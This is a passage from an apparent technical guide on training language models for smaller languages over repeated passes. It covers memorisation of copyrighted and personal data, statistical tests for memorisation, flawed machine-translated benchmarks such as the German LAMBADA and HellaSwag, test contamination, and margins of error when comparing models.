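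### Copyrighted and personal text

*Position* (2025) argues that privacy research pays too much attention to memorisation, and describes the risk from text that appears fewer than four times in training as insignificant. That argument assumes very few passes over the data, whereas in an eight-pass run the model reads every page at least eight times.

Recitation can infringe copyright if the text is a novel or a newspaper article. The GDPR, the European data protection law, also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A developer can delete a page from the corpus, but removing what a finished model has learned from it is much harder. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into training data and then tried to recover details such as a person's university. With 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the missing detail almost every time if the prompt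 contained the rest of the biography, and much less often if it contained only the name. A model trained on differently worded versions still revealed the facts.

In the same study, the final model had not memorised the texts when the researchers inserted them only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorised more than usual when they inserted them only in the last quarter. A developer could therefore leave sensitive sources out of the later passes, and should never oversample them. This evidence comes from models with 1 billion parameters.

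### Making the memorisation test valid

Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.02%.

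They recommend scoring each passage by the probability that the model gives to its true continuation and comparing it with N control passages. If c controls score at least as high, the chance of a false alarm is:

(c + 1)/(N + 1)

If only 9 of 999 control passages score at least as high as a tested passage, that passage has a p-value of 1%. Testing 1,000 passages at that level would still flag about 10 by chance. The controls must resemble the tested passages, so for a Basque model they could be Basque Wikipedia articles written after the developer collected the corpus.

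A match usually has to be at least 50 tokens long to count as memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, equates this to about 37 English words, but the number depends on the tokenizer. In Norwegian Bokmål, 50 tokens is 41 words with the tokenizer that Samuel and colleagues built and 28 with Mistral's. Cooper wrote the note because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite a study whose headline figures counted five-word matches. The prompts in that study also contained detailed summaries of the passages they were meant to recover.

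In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested DFM Decoder, a 7-billion-parameter Danish model. Its developers had continued training an English model on new text that was two thirds Danish, making about three passes over the Danish corpus. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents, sampled 10 continuations of each, and searched the whole corpus for matches. Near-exact recall, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.038 to 0.046 over the three stages of training. Even with no prompt, 11% of the model's texts contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the Danish corpus, and the longest matches were mostly formulaic notices from old newspapers.

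A check for copied text should search the whole corpus, not only the prompted document. Across the three models in the study, 1% to 2% of continuations matched the next 50 tokens of the prompted document, while 9% to 14% contained a long match from somewhere in the corpus. Barmina and colleagues warn that none of their scores corresponds to a legal threshold.

### Benchmarks that mislead

Validation loss understates what a model gains from added English, so a developer also needs tests of knowledge and language. Such tests are scarce for most smaller languages, and many of those that exist are machine translations from English.

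Aynetdinov and colleagues found that translation had changed what some German tests measure. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the story. One English item ends with two people walking "towards Bob". The German version ends "auf Bob zu", because German puts part of the verb last, so the model had to predict the particle "zu" instead of the name. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Earlier translators had handled the opening and the possible endings separately, so in some items the parts no longer formed a German sentence.

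The researchers retranslated each item as a whole, using a 72-billion-parameter translation model, and checked automatically that the word to predict was still the right one. They dropped the items that could not be fixed, 47 of 10,042 in HellaSwag and 3 of 5,153 in LAMBADA. Finnish would need similar care because a noun's case ending depends on the verb, so a possible answer translated alone may have the wrong ending. The items would still have American subject matter, even with better translation.

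*NorEval* (2025) describes a set of tests that avoids translated benchmarks of this kind. It has 24 Norwegian datasets made by people, five of them new, including tests of punctuation and idioms. Eight are in Nynorsk, the less common written standard. Native speakers wrote the prompts, and volunteers answered 50 questions from each of five tests to estimate human performance. These estimates are rough, since a score of 90% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. The paper also criticises NLEBench, an earlier Norwegian set, because seven of its nine datasets were uncorrected machine translations.

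Tests can also be too hard to reveal overfitting. The Goldfish models averaged 28.2% on a reading test where guessing scores 25%, so a drop caused by overfitting would not be visible. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, they averaged 78.8%, which leaves room to see a decline.

Repeating the training text also makes leaked test questions a bigger problem. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, a single copy of a question in 100 billion training tokens raised scores on three of the tests without making the models better at new questions. The developer should search the corpus for every test item before training.

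### Margins of error and a smaller sibling

When two models answer the same questions, the developer can calculate a narrower margin of error than by treating their answers as independent. If b is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total, the first model leads by (b − c)/n. When b and c are similar, the standard error is about:

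√(b + c)/n

Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, model A correctly answers 60 that model B gets wrong, and B correctly answers 40 that A gets wrong. A leads by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point, so the difference is just about significant. Treating the two models' answers as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points for scores near 50%.

This margin does not include the variation between training runs. Few developers can afford to train the full model three times, but three runs of a small test model with different random starts give a rough estimate of this variation. Developers should also choose the final checkpoint by validation loss, because choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates that score.

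The most informative check is to compare the model with a smaller one trained on the same text for the same number of passes. The larger model should have a lower validation loss, and if it does not, it has probably made too many passes for its size. If its loss is lower but its test scores are worse, the first thing to check is whether the difference in scores exceeds the margin of error, since the gap between the Finnish 8B and 13B models was well within it. It helps to train the smaller model first, because larger models overfit after fewer passes on the same corpus. If the small model's validation loss starts to rise after six passes, the large one should make fewer than six with the same settings.
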